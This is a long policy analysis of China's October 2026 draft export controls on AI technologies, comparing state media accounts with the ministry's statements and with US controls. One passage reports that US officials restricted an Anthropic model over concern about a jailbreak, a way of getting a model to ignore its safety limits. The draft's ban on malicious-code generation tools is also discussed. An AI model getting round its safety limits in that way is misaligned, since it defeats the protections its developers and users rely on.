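DeepSeek made no comparable statement in the days that followed. It did not immediately reply to Reuters on 23 October. On Sunday 25 October, Stan repeated that DeepSeek had not replied and noted that she had not independently verified the post. Tian and Huang gave the scope of MiniMax's registration but nothing similar for DeepSeek.

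DeepSeek's silence is weak evidence either way. The company was not publicly traded, so it had no public investors to inform. MiniMax had not answered Reuters either, but it confirmed the registration about six hours after the Reuters report appeared.

DeepSeek probably registered. Yuyuan Tantian named both companies in one sentence, presumably relying on one source, and that source was right about MiniMax. But MiniMax's statement showed that the second half of the sentence was imprecise, and DeepSeek has not corrected or narrowed it. The public therefore doesn't know whether DeepSeek registered a single model or its whole range, whether it included models still in development, or whether it had released or licensed anything new by 22 October.

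V4-Pro does little to explain why DeepSeek would register, because its weights were already public and so outside the controls. The model is also below the draft's size threshold, although it might still meet the threshold for training computation or capability. Registration would make more sense for a successor or for a private licence to a foreign customer, but neither DeepSeek nor the account has mentioned either.

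A registration also does not show that a model met any threshold. The duty applies to technologies listed in the draft, so registering suggests that the company thought a listed technology was involved, though it may have been unsure and registered anyway. The draft's AI entries cover agents and computing clusters as well as large models, so a company might register because of an agent technology it licenses along with an unremarkable model. Outsiders cannot tell which of these cases applies without seeing the forms.

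### A form with a space for the recipient

The fields on the form suit an ordinary sale. If MiniMax licenses a model to a software company in Germany, it can enter that company as the recipient, Germany as the destination, customer service as the use and the licence fee as the value. If a customer in Brazil licenses the same model, MiniMax fills in another form.

Open release does not fit this pattern. A developer that publishes weights usually charges nothing and doesn't know who will download them, where those people live or what they will do with the model. A permissive licence also lets those people pass the weights on to others who never deal with the developer, so it is impossible to complete a separate form for each recipient.

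MiniMax said it had completed the registration needed for open release, so there must be some accepted way to fill in the form. The company might name the website that hosts the files as the recipient, such as Hugging Face, an American platform where many Chinese developers publish, or it might write "the public" and "worldwide". The ministry may also have told companies privately what to enter. Neither the announcement nor the spokesperson's answers explain this.

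What the ministry learns depends on who counts as the recipient. If it is the hosting platform, the ministry records one export to one American company, although users in a hundred countries may be running the model by the end of the week. If it is the public, the ministry knows that the weights are going everywhere but not who will use them. In both cases the useful information is the model's name and release date, which the ministry has before the weights leave China. Getting this information early may well be the main point, since no one can stop an open release after publication.

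According to the lawyers in Yuyuan Tantian's article, companies still wanted clearer instructions. An obvious topic for those instructions would be how to register an open release. DeepSeek and MiniMax apparently know a way that works, but unless they or the ministry publish it, the next developer will have to ask again.

### Why a licence may still be needed later

When the revised catalogue takes effect, the duty to register ends and the new licence requirements and bans apply. The ministries did not write that an earlier registration would count as a licence, or that registered models would be exempt.

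This hardly matters for some models. If MiniMax registers a model in October and publishes its weights in November, the weights will already be in the public domain when the catalogue takes effect in January (a made-up date). The exemption for public technology should then cover them, if it remains in the final text, and MiniMax would not need a licence.

The status of the models "expected to be released" is less certain. If one is delayed from November to February, it will come out under the new rules, and MiniMax will have to compare it with the final list. It may fall below every threshold and need nothing, or it may be restricted, in which case open release should qualify for the automatic licence. It could also be prohibited, for instance if the developer trained it on what Chinese law calls core data. The October registration does not settle which outcome applies, because the company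 made that assessment itself, against a draft that could still change.

Contracts that license a model to an individual foreign customer raise a further difficulty because they can run for years. The ministries have not suggested that they would make a customer return weights received in November, but the customer will usually want the next version, and sending it abroad would be a new export. If that version is restricted and runs on the customer's own servers, the developer will need an export licence. The spokesperson mentioned easier treatment for lower-risk deployments, such as those in a company's own cloud abroad, but did not extend it to customers' servers in general. A foreign business that read in October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had "won approval", and then signed a three-year contract, might find that the registration covered only the first delivery.

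## Is most Chinese AI still free to export?

The commerce ministry was the first to say that the great majority of Chinese AI technology would stay free to export, and Yuyuan Tantian said so later. The claim is clearly true if one counts kinds of technology, but for the most capable Chinese models it depends largely on whether the developer publishes the weights.

### Where the claim came from

In the CCTV News Q&A of 16 October 2026, the ministry's spokesperson was asked whether local deployment, API access and other ways of taking AI models abroad would count as technology exports once the catalogue took effect. The spokesperson replied that this depended on whether restricted technology left China. The spokesperson described the controls on AI as precise and limited, and said companies could still freely export the great majority of AI technologies after the controls formally took effect,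 but immediately added that local deployment abroad of restricted AI technology would fall under the controls.

Yicai published this answer twice that afternoon, first at 16:15 under a headline about local deployment abroad counting as an export, and again 84 seconds later under a headline that mentioned the great majority. Both headlines were accurate, but each alone gave a rather different impression of the rules.

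Six days later Yuyuan Tantian repeated the sentence from the second headline without crediting the ministry. It changed little apart from replacing "take effect" with "land". A reader could easily mistake the sentence for fresh news or for the account's own judgment of the rules.

The claim that most Chinese AI will remain free to export is a forecast about a draft that the ministries could still change. Neither the spokesperson nor the account explained how to count the majority. Nobody has published a total for Chinese AI technologies to compare with the 23 in the draft, and the entries vary widely in scope, since a single one can cover the best models of several companies.

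An AI technology missing from this catalogue could still need a licence under another Chinese control list. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that translated the July 2025 version, describes the catalogue as one of three major documents listing what China controls. The other two cover dual-use items, which have both civilian and military applications.

### What the draft would list

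**Large models.** According to Rong, who went through the ministries' annex, a large model's core technology would fall into the restricted class if the model meets any one of the three tests Yuyuan Tantian cited: at least 10²⁶ operations in training, at least two trillion parameters, or a top-ten rank. A common rule of thumb helps show which test a model is likely to meet first. It puts the number of training operations at about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. By this estimate, a model that uses all of its two trillion parameters for every token would reach 10²⁶ operations after about eight trillion tokens.

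Many large models use only a small part of their parameters at a time. For example, a hypothetical model with three trillion parameters might use 50 billion for each token and train on 30 trillion tokens. The formula gives 9 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of the threshold, but the model would still need a licence because of its size. The parameter test is probably the stricter one for such models. This assumes that officials count all the parameters, as Rong did.

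The ranking test is harder to apply. Neither Rong nor Yuyuan Tantian named a league table, and models rank differently on different benchmarks. A developer also can't be sure of a model's rank before other people have tried it. Even then, a model in eighth place in March may be fourteenth by June because competitors have released better ones.

A ranking has the advantage of adjusting as the field advances. A fixed threshold of two trillion parameters will cover more ordinary models as sizes grow, unless the ministries raise it. The spokesperson did promise to remove technologies from the list once they are no longer advanced.

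The ban on models trained on core data and the licence requirement for those trained on important data apply to models of any size. China's Data Security Law describes core data as data that bears on national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods or major public interests. Ministries and regional governments draw up their own lists of important data. A small medical model trained on patient records from a whole province might need a licence, while a much larger model trained on public web pages might not.

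In these two entries of the draft, "core" and "important" describe the training data, and a leading model trained on neither kind would at most be restricted. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the English-language state newspaper Global Times, quotes the industry researcher Zhao Qiuyan as saying that "core large models" are prohibited and "important large models" restricted, which is easy to misread as a ban on China's leading models.

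**Agents.** For agents, Rong lists three abilities, any one of which would put the technology in the restricted class:

- planning, if the agent can split a job into a chain of at least 20 subtasks, with at least 80 percent precision in the splitting and 90 percent success on the subtasks
- teamwork, if at least 60 agents can work together at once, taking no more than twice as long as a single agent and agreeing at least 85 percent of the time
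- tool use, if the agent can call on at least 200 outside tools, picks the right one at least 90 percent of the time, and succeeds as often when it combines three or more

These numbers are less demanding than they look, because an agent could meet the planning test and still fail most of its jobs. If each of 20 subtasks succeeds 90 percent of the time, and one failure ruins the job, the agent finishes about 12 percent of its jobs (0.9 to the power of 20). Rong expected the office agents of Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu to be candidates for control if the companies transferred them abroad or deployed them there.

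A separate set of conditions covers agents that make fast decisions in changing surroundings. To be covered, an agent must, among other things, respond within 200 milliseconds, control at least ten units and beat 90 percent of people in standard game tests. Rong linked this entry to military technology but noted that it might also cover systems NetEase and Tencent have built to play video games. The companies could still sell the games abroad, since a game is a product, but they could not freely transfer the decision-making engine behind it.

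The ban on agents for sensitive state uses applies only to those that already meet the tests for the restricted class.

**Chips and clusters.** The chip entries cover the design of AI processors, flash memory and working memory. Rong thought the threshold was fairly low, with criteria such as a manufacturing process of 14 nanometres or finer, support for floating-point arithmetic, and advanced packaging. Global Times mentioned AI chips with 2.5- and 3-dimensional designs, in which the parts sit side by side on a shared base or are stacked.

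In Rong's reading, Cambricon, Horizon Robotics, Huawei's chip arm HiSilicon and the memory maker CXMT could no longer freely sell their designs to foreigners, but could still export finished chips.

The cluster entries cover systems with more than 10,000 accelerator cards, the specialised processors used to train and run large models. A Chinese company would need a licence to build a complete centre of that size for a customer in the Middle East or Southeast Asia, or to hand over the source code of its management software.

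**Cyber tools.** The ban on generating malicious code also covers mutating it, which usually means altering the code so that security software no longer recognises it. The spokesperson warned that attackers could use this technology against critical infrastructure, defence and government systems, and that groups outside any state's control might obtain it.

A good general-purpose model can do some of this work too. If that ability alone triggered the ban, developers could not export China's best models at all, and the ministry's promise of automatic licences for open release would make little sense. The ministries therefore probably mean specialised tools, but the spokesperson did not say how to distinguish a specialised tool from a capable coding model.

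Global Times also reported entries for AI information processing and for voiceprint recognition, which identifies people by their voices. The proposal would ban exporting at least three of the 23 AI technologies outright: models trained on core data, high-performance agents for sensitive state uses, and malicious-code generation. Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) reproduced the annex within minutes of its release and put the bans on core-data models and agents at the top, so many readers of Chinese business news saw the bans before the assurances.

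### Four kinds of treatment

The spokesperson's sentence covers situations that differ a good deal for the company involved.

| Treatment | What the exporter has to do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the rules | Nothing under the catalogue | API access, apps, light on-device use, weights already public, models below every threshold |
| Automatic licence | File, then export almost at once | New open release of a restricted model, a restricted model in the developer's own cloud abroad |
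| Ordinary licence | Apply and wait for a decision | An unpublished restricted model on a foreign customer's servers |
| Prohibition | The technology may not be exported | A model trained on core data, malicious-code generation |

Only exports that the rules don't cover are free in the everyday sense. The ministry may also have counted exports under automatic licences as free, since it said that companies would "basically" be able to export as soon as they had filed. The difference would be small for most companies, but they would still need a licence, so officials would know about the export beforehand and have a natural point at which to step in if they later wanted to slow a release.

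Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) gave the size threshold and both exemptions for open models in one line beneath its headline. Someone at a Chinese AI company could work out from that line most of how the rules applied to them.

The two exemptions for open models also differ in standing. The main text of Announcement No. 48, as Xinhua reproduced it, excludes technology already in the public domain. On automatic licences, it refers readers to the annex and mentions them only for biomedicine. The spokesperson explained how they would work for AI. Both exemptions could still change with the final list.

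The spokesperson said the controls did not cover API access, apps or light on-device use, but was referring to companies using *restricted* models and did not mention prohibited ones. Foreign customers might still be able to use a model trained on core data through an API, because the weights would stay in China, but the ministry had not promised this.

### Four exports

A translation agency in Berlin uses an API to send documents to a top-ten Chinese model and receives German text in return. If the developer runs the model in China, the weights stay there. No restricted technology leaves the country, so the agency and the developer need nothing from the ministry.

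The developer may prefer to serve European customers from Frankfurt, because the answers arrive faster. If the weights are not public, it must first copy them to Germany, which counts as an export even though the agency notices no difference. The spokesperson said that a developer using its own cloud abroad could get an automatic licence. It is less clear whether a developer could also get one if it rented the machines from a German company, as many software firms would. The ministry's phrase "own cloud and other situations where the risk is relatively controllable" leaves officials room to decide either way.

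Suppose a bank in Jakarta wants to run a top-ten model on its own servers because using an API would send customer records outside its building. If the model's weights are public, the bank can download them, and the catalogue does not apply.

If the weights are not public, the developer has to send them to Jakarta. The model is restricted because of its rank, and deploying it locally abroad counts as an export under the ministry's answer. The easing for a company's own cloud probably would not help, because the servers belong to the bank. The developer would have to apply for an ordinary licence, which the ministry could refuse.

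The extra help promised to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization may not change this, because a commercial contract with a bank hardly counts as training, technology sharing or joint rule-writing.

If a phone maker in India bought a Chinese model with three billion parameters that runs on the phone and summarises messages, the model would normally be far below all three tests and so not on the list. Even if the developer had made it by shrinking a restricted model, the ministry's exemption for light on-device deployment should cover it.

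If the developer trained the small model on important data, it would be restricted like a large one, but the on-device exemption would probably still apply, since it covers restricted models. If the developer used core data, the model would be prohibited and the phone maker could not rely on the exemption. The spokesperson also gave no upper limit for "light", so it is unclear whether a model that needs a powerful laptop qualifies.

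**A developer openly releases a new top-ten model.** The model is restricted until its weights are public, so the developer first files for an automatic licence and can then publish almost at once. After publication, the model is in the public domain and anyone can run it, including the bank in Jakarta.

The ministry would treat a release to the whole world less strictly than a delivery to one bank, which would be odd if its only concern were keeping capable models out of foreign hands. The spokesperson said the easing was meant to support open-source innovation. This is plausible, because Chinese developers have won many foreign users by publishing their models' weights. The government also seems to worry more about private transfers than about open releases. Rong argued that Meta's attempt to buy Manus did much to prompt the new controls.

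Timing may still cause trouble, because developers have to decide whether they need a licence before users have rated the model. A developer that expects to rank twelfth may publish the weights without a licence, then find that users rate the model seventh. No one has explained whether this would break the rules. A careful company would probably apply for a licence anyway.

If the final rules follow the catalogue's usual logic, a model trained on core data also could not get an automatic licence. No company can get a licence to export a prohibited technology, even if it plans to publish it openly.

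### What Yuyuan Tantian left out

A reader relying on the 22 October article would get three of these cases roughly right but would have no warning about the bank in Jakarta. The ministry had answered all of them on 16 October, so readers can compare its answers with what the article included.

| The ministry's answers, 16 October | The article, 22 October |
|---|---|
| API access, apps, online software and light on-device use are outside the controls | Repeated almost word for word |
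| Most AI technologies will stay free to export | Repeated almost word for word |
| Local deployment abroad of restricted technology is an export | Left out |
| A company's own cloud abroad can qualify for an automatic licence | Left out, though own computing centres appear |
| Open release can have an automatic licence, and public technology is outside the rules | Repeated |
| Malicious-code generation is prohibited, AI-assisted discovery of flaws restricted | Left out |
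| The ministries will remove outdated technologies from the list | Left out |

The most serious omission is the sentence on local deployment. In the ministry's answer, it comes between the assurance about the great majority and the list of exempt services. Yuyuan Tantian used the sentences on either side of it, in reverse order, and told readers that AI companies could carry on with their normal business. It mentioned the exemption for API access twice in the same part of the article.

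The Chinese wording makes this worse because the terms for the exempt and controlled activities are similar. The exempt activity, light on-device use, is *bendi duance qinglianghua bushu*, which begins with the word for "local" and ends with the word for "deployment". The controlled activity is *haiwai bendihua bushu*, or local deployment overseas. A reader who sees only the exempt term could reasonably conclude that local deployment is allowed, although the ministry had said the opposite about deployment on foreign customers' servers.

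State media in general did not drop the sentence on local deployment. Xinhua's own long report, published late on 16 October, gave the assurance and then that sentence. Yuyuan Tantian's writers had the whole answer but chose a shorter version, perhaps to keep it easy for general readers. They cut the sentence that a foreign business customer most needed.

The article discusses safety at length but leaves out the cyber tools, the ministry's own leading example of a dangerous technology. It groups the main controls under data, sensitive uses and computing power, and the tools fit none of these well, which may be why it omits them. A ban on exporting malicious code would have been easy to defend, since few foreign readers would object to it.

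Not every omission made the rules look milder, since the writers also left out the easing for a company's own cloud and the promise to remove outdated technologies, both of which would have reassured companies. They also reported some controls that the spokesperson had not described, such as the ban on models trained on core data and the thresholds for large models.

The thresholds, however, appear in the third part, as an example of how clear the rules are, and not in the first part, which lists what the rules cover. Someone who read only the first part would think that a model became a concern only through its training data or its use, and would not learn that a model could need a licence because of its size or ranking alone.

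### How much is "most"?

The claim is very likely true by number of technologies, because the list has just 23 entries, most of them with a minimum level of performance. Chinese companies sell software that spots cracks in machine parts, forecasts a shop's sales or answers routine customer questions with a modest language model, and such systems would normally meet none of the new tests. The spokesperson also said that most of the proposed entries across all three fields had specific technical criteria, which should help companies see that they are not affected.

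The answer varies by field, though. In chip design, Rong's reading suggests that the controls would cover the core designs of most leading Chinese companies, so most of the chip technology worth exporting was arguably on the list.

The result for the leading language models is different again. Rong applied the tests for size and ranking to four of them. An August 2026 TMTPost article, *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里* (roughly, "Ten-trillion-parameter models are bound to be caged"), gives parameter counts for two of them.

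| Model and developer | Parameters | Test met | Position under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, Moonshot | 2.8 trillion | Size | Public weights outside the rules |
| Qwen3.8-Max, Alibaba | 3.5 trillion, the figure for Qwen 3.8 | Size | Public weights outside the rules |
| ERNIE 5.0, Baidu | More than 2 trillion | Size | Restricted, because the weights are not public |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeepSeek | 1.6 trillion | Top-ten rank | Public weights outside the rules |

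All four models meet at least one test. Three of them stay outside the controls only because their developers have published the weights, and the exemption covers only the published versions. If Alibaba reserved a stronger version of Qwen3.8-Max for paying customers, that version would be restricted.

Foreign customers could still use ERNIE 5.0 through its API, but Baidu would need an ordinary licence to install the model on a customer's servers abroad. The same would probably apply to the models ByteDance was developing in August, which TMTPost said had several trillion parameters, unless ByteDance published them.

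Four models are a small sample, and Rong picked well-known ones. They are also the kind of model foreign companies worry about losing access to. The spokesperson's "great majority" is a poor guide to these models, since the draft would list the technology behind all four.

These models remain available abroad because they were released openly and public weights are exempt. Their successors would depend on the automatic licence instead. If the ministries dropped that licence from the final rules, the developer of the next top-ten model would have to apply for an ordinary licence before publishing it. The number of listed technologies would still be 23, and the spokesperson could repeat the statement about the great majority.

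## How did state media explain the rules and compare them with American controls?

On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry's spokesperson defended the draft by saying that all major economies control exports in these fields and that China was following international practice. On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian defended it by saying that China was not taking America's path. In six days the official emphasis had moved a long way, from China's similarity to other countries to its difference from America. The two claims are compatible, since two countries can both control exports but design their controls differently.

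### The reasons given on 16 October

The CCTV News Q&A contains the fullest official reasoning. The spokesperson said that AI, biomedicine and solar technology were increasingly used in sensitive fields, and that the government wanted to keep technology from getting out of control or spreading improperly while protecting ordinary exchange with other countries.

The spokesperson gave two reasons for the AI entries. The first was safety, meaning preventing misuse and keeping AI under human control. The second was openness and cooperation, which the ministry linked to the easier treatment of open release. Openness explains the exemptions better than the list itself, because a country that wanted only openness would not need export controls.

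Foreign specialists differ on how much weight Chinese officials give to AI safety. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes the World AI Conference held in Shanghai that July. Alvin Wang Graylin found that regulators still cared mainly about information security and the content of AI output, and gave little attention to catastrophic misuse or loss of human control. Paul Triolo, who also attended, thought this was beginning to change and called President Xi Jinping's remarks on AI safety groundbreaking. The spokesperson's main example, software that writes malicious code, fits either account, because governments worried about hacking long before they worried about losing control of AI. The spokesperson did not explain how limiting exports would stop a model from escaping its developer's control inside China.

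In its long report that night, Xinhua put safety first and openness second, as the ministry had. It left out the sentence about other major economies, did not mention the United States, and put the claim that the revision was routine in the last paragraph.

Global Times, writing in English, was blunter. In its headline, it called the draft a "necessary step" to safeguard national security, and it repeatedly warned that core technology could flow out of the country. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, told the paper that the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain and South Korea all manage technology exports. He also complained that certain countries restrict Chinese research while forcing China to transfer technology, and said the catalogue would help prevent cutting-edge technologies from being "cherry-picked". An unnamed solar executive gave a commercial reason, saying new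 technologies could lose momentum if they spread in a disorderly way.

| | Xinhua, 16 October | Global Times, 16 October | Yuyuan Tantian, 22 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main reason for the rules | Keeping AI safe and under human control | National security and keeping core technology at home | Drawing a clear boundary, so that business can carry on |
| Other countries | No comparison | Many do the same, and some obstruct China | The United States takes a different path |
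| China's own position | A partner for the Global South | Once an importer of technology, now also an exporter | Once on the defensive, now able to shape rules |

The timing probably explains much of the difference. On 16 October the outlets had to justify new controls. By 22 October people were talking about a ban, and Yuyuan Tantian wanted to calm them. The last part of its article still returned to preventing technology leaks, which Global Times had stressed.

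### The argument for a Chinese way

Yuyuan Tantian described two American approaches to AI exports. In the first, Washington treats countries differently, as in the AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025. In the second, it builds a camp of allies. Yuyuan Tantian's example was a "coalition strategy" it attributed to Anthropic's chief executive, in which democracies control the AI supply chain, recruit more members and isolate their rivals. In the outlet's view, both approaches rest on the idea that whoever holds the most advanced AI has the advantage in making the rules.

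The writers said that China regulates acts of export rather than the technology itself, and that it can use measurable criteria because testing a model costs little and open release lets many parties do it. The ministry's spokesperson had presented safety and openness as two goals that the rules had to balance. The writers went further, claiming that openness helps to produce safety. If they are right, a government can list large models as sensitive and still let developers publish them almost immediately.

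### What Washington had done

The Chinese writers' description of the Diffusion Framework is fair but incomplete. The US Commerce Department published the framework in the last days of the Biden administration. The newsletter AI Central describes it as a worldwide licensing system with three tiers of countries. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced AI chips with few limits, most other countries faced caps, and buyers in China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo could expect a refusal. As the Chinese writers noted, the department also controlled exports of the weights of some advanced models.

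But the Trump administration rescinded the framework in May 2025, before companies had to comply with most of it. The article's phrase *ceng sheji* ("had once designed") hints that the plan belonged to the past, though the article did not mention that it had been rescinded 17 months earlier.

The state media writers also left out how the American framework treated open models. Caixin Global (2025) reported when the framework came out that American officials had exempted advanced open-source models because they thought the economic and social benefits outweighed the potential threats. The American rule that the writers used as a contrast therefore treated published weights much as the Chinese draft does.

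The coalition strategy comes from Dario Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei did propose that a coalition of democracies secure its supply chain, block or delay its adversaries' access to chips, and isolate the worst of them while winning support elsewhere. The paraphrase omits the other half of the plan, which was to share the benefits of AI with countries that supported the coalition and eventually offer its adversaries the same bargain. Amodei runs a company and does not make American export policy.

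In June 2026 Amodei's company, Anthropic, became the target of that policy. According to Schneider (2026) in *Emergency Pod*, for the China and technology newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk, Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on a Tuesday, and it was offline by Friday. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau had restricted foreign access to the model through an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that can impose a licence requirement on one company without a published rule. The apparent trigger was concern about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safety limits. *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from FDD, a Washington think tank, instead cites the hacking abilities of Anthropic's latest products and says the department had lifted the controls by 9 July.

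Yuyuan Tantian did not mention this episode, although it was only four months old and concerned a model, while the Diffusion Framework was mainly about chips. The episode fits neither of the two American approaches described in the article. The letter cut off users in Canada, a close ally, so Washington was not distinguishing between allies and rivals.

The episode would have partly supported state media's contrast between Chinese and American controls. The American letter restricted foreigners' use of an online service, which the Chinese draft does not cover, and officials sent it privately, while the Chinese ministries published their criteria and asked for comments. But the episode would also have made the contrast less clear, because the Commerce Department had acted on a particular danger in a particular model, hacking, which was also the Chinese ministry's leading example.

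American policy also had a promotional side, which the article ignored. In March, Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) described a two-track policy in which Washington was reviewing exports of advanced chips in tiers while inviting groups of American companies to sell complete packages of AI technology abroad. Its account of American policy was more current than the one Yuyuan Tantian offered seven months later.

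American controls were also less settled than the article suggests. According to AI Central, the Trump administration partly relaxed its chip restrictions in December 2025, and members of Congress responded in March 2026 with the Chip Security Act, a bill to build tracking technology into chips. As late as December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described American controls as facing a choice between bargaining with China and strictly enforcing limits on chips and computing power, and expected something in between.

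### How different are the two systems?

The writers presented the draft's numerical thresholds as a product of China's approach, but the best known, 10²⁶ training operations, was already common in American rules. Under President Biden's October 2023 executive order, it determined which developers had to report to the government. The Diffusion Framework used it for closed model weights, and California's 2025 frontier AI law also uses it.

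A defender of the article could reasonably argue that a shared threshold is an advantage because companies and foreign regulators already know how to count training operations, and that the consequences of crossing it matter more than who set it first. This argument supports the choice of threshold, but not the claim that measurable criteria set China apart.

Even the draft's shifting threshold, a rank among the world's ten best models, has a rough American parallel. The Diffusion Framework did not control closed models weaker than the best open one, so its scope would also have changed as open models improved.

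American export law also regulates acts. A company in California may own and improve a controlled chip design without an export licence, but needs one to send the design to certain buyers. The writers' distinction between acts and technologies makes more sense as a description of how finely the Chinese draft separates kinds of export. The draft treats an open release more lightly than a private delivery of the same model.

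The American rules reached further abroad than the Chinese ones. Under the Diffusion Framework, Caixin Global explained, Washington claimed authority over some model weights that companies developed with American chips, wherever those companies were. The Chinese ministry's test covers only technology that leaves China, so it would have little effect on a company in Singapore that trains its own model there. The state media articles didn't make this comparison, though it would have supported their case better than the thresholds did.

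Near its end, the article described China's standards as transparent, non-discriminatory and based on objective technical indicators. But earlier it had repeated the ministry's promise of "more convenience and support", as worded in Yicai's text of the ministry's answer, for certain technology exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. Countries outside the organisation do not get this help, even if their purpose is harmless.

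Graylin and colleagues report that 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the Shanghai-based organisation on 16 July 2026. The signatories included Russia, Pakistan, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela, but also Brazil and Indonesia. No major Western democracy joined. At the conference that opened the next day, Xi promised 5,000 training places over five years for participants from developing countries.

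The best reply is that China applies the same technical criteria to every destination and merely gives its partners some extra help, as countries routinely do in trade agreements. The help covers only a few purposes, and the draft, unlike the American framework, doesn't list countries whose buyers should expect a refusal. That difference is large for a buyer in the bottom American tier.

Still, both governments would make some exports easier for a group of partners, so "non-discriminatory" is too strong a word. It also describes only the published criteria. Officials will decide ordinary licences case by case, and the interim registration form already includes a field for the country of destination. Only the officials' decisions will show whether they treat a hospital in Warsaw and one in Minsk alike.

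The claim that many parties can test a model for danger is partly right. Someone with the weights can run thousands of experiments for a tiny fraction of the cost of training, and can also examine the model's internals, which an API user can't.

Skill is a harder problem than cost. Triolo argues that evaluators need to understand training systems, the internal workings of models and how test results can mislead, and that institutions learn much of this by building frontier models themselves. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Chinese evaluator that most impressed Triolo, trains its own large models. This gives some support to the view Yuyuan Tantian opposed, that developers of frontier models are best placed to judge the risks of those models. Triolo also saw little public evidence that the laboratory can legally demand early access to other companies' models, so the independent checks by institutes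 and government departments that Yuyuan Tantian described were still partly a hope.

Testing also takes more resources than the article implies. Several Chinese participants told Graylin that American limits on chips can make AI less safe because they leave laboratories with fewer resources for testing.

An automatic licence also leaves almost no time for anyone to examine an unpublished model before its weights are released, and nobody can recall the weights if a tester later finds something alarming. Developers may have tested the model at home first, and China's filing system for public chatbots requires some assessment. But if Graylin is right about what regulators look for, that assessment mostly covers content.

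### Was the revision routine?

The procedure has a long history, as the ministry said, and some outside evidence supports the official description. According to Trivium China's *Rethinking technology export controls* (2026), the catalogue rarely makes the news, unlike the separate controls on dual-use goods such as gallium, graphite and rare earths, which Beijing has used to retaliate against Washington. In early June, four months before the draft, the research firm discussed a paper by leading Chinese state scientists on how to choose which technologies to restrict. The scientists considered the catalogue's existing management weak and opaque. Trivium China saw their work as fairly ordinary industrial policy, of a kind also found in the United States.

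The draft's content was harder to call routine. Zhao Qiuyan, an industry researcher whom Global Times quoted in support of the draft, called the listing of certain AI technologies "a new measure" and "a new paradigm". It is also not obvious why officials making a routine update would need companies to start registering exports on the day they published a draft.

Many foreign observers saw the limits as a response to the United States. The Reuters report that AsiaOne carried on 17 October described the draft as part of Beijing's competition with Washington. When news of possible limits first came out in July, Hsiao (2026) argued in *Beijing's rumored AI model debate signals new era of technology controls* that China would be mirroring recent American moves, with both governments treating their best models as strategic assets. In a podcast that month, Trivium China described pressure from "opposite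 ends of the pipeline", with Beijing moving to limit the spread of Chinese open models abroad and Washington moving to limit their spread in America.

It is unclear from the dates whether Beijing was copying Washington. Yuyuan Tantian said work on the draft began in the first half of 2026, which could have been before or after the American letter on Fable 5 arrived in mid-June. The meetings with Chinese technology firms that Reuters reported took place at about the same time as the letter. Officials may have started before the letter and taken it into account later.

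China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) notes that the draft appeared after Xi's recent visit to the United States, when the two governments had agreed to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods and begin talks on AI. Wendy Cutler, a trade specialist, took the draft as a sign that the trade truce was fragile and warned that Washington might respond with its own restrictions. Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics was closer to the official account, pointing out that an export control is usually not an export ban.

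Kristy Loke, writing with Graylin and Triolo before the draft appeared, had also expected moderation. Loke argued that Beijing saw openness as a long-term strategy and would probably ban clear misuse, sort open models by risk and avoid a blanket prohibition. The October draft was fairly close to that forecast. Graylin was less sure that openness would last, and listed among the sceptics' arguments that Beijing might adopt the kind of restrictions it condemns.

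### Stopping transfers and shaping rules

Yuyuan Tantian's last section, on export management as a national capability, suggests why a government committed to open release would still want the controls. Yuyuan Tantian called the small-scale use of this capability "targeted interception" of individual transfers. On a large scale, it expected China to gain a greater say in what it called the global technology contest as more multilateral bodies accepted or aligned with China's standards. It did not name the World AI Cooperation Organization here, but that is the obvious place to start. Graylin thought that China did intend to compete for influence over standards through the organisation, although most of the organisation's programme was training and help for developing countries.

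The writers objected that America uses its lead in AI to gain an advantage in making rules. That criticism is in tension with their description of how China, as it reaches the front in more technologies, could turn its own export rules into international influence. They would presumably answer that other countries could adopt China's standards freely, while Washington withholds technology to get its way, but those standards determine what China itself will withhold.

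The message about interception is easier to reconcile with the reassurance to companies. If officials can find and stop the few transfers that worry them, they can leave the rest of the trade alone. A precise control does less damage to Chinese exporters than a broad one, and the government gives up less by using it. Catherine Thorbecke's Straits Times column *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) gave much the same reading the next day, arguing that Beijing was still letting models flow out while making clear that it could stop them.

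Interception is harder to reconcile with the promise of objective technical criteria. Officials can tell from a count of parameters or training operations that a model is powerful, but not that a joint venture is a cover for leaking technology. To decide that, they have to judge who the foreign partner is, who owns it and what it plans to do with the model, so two companies asking to export the same technology could get different answers.

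## What did the post tell users outside China?

Companies in many countries were already building products on Chinese models when Yuyuan Tantian published its article on 22 October 2026. The article mainly covered what Chinese developers could still do. Foreign readers had to work out the consequences, which depend on whether they use a model as a service, already hold its weights, or are waiting for the next one.

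### How much do people abroad use Chinese models?

No one has a full count, but the best public figures come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use hundreds of models through one API. It records how many tokens each model processes.

In 2025 OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz studied 100 trillion of these tokens. According to ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*, the share of Chinese open models rose from 1.2 percent in late 2024 to nearly 30 percent within a few months of 2025. CodeSOTA's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) put Chinese developers' share among the nine largest vendors at 52 percent in mid-April 2026, up from 15 percent a year earlier. People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026) reported that Chinese models processed 119.1 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the week of 9 to 15 November. That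 was their 29th week in a row in first place, so the lead began in late April and continued after the announcement of 16 October.

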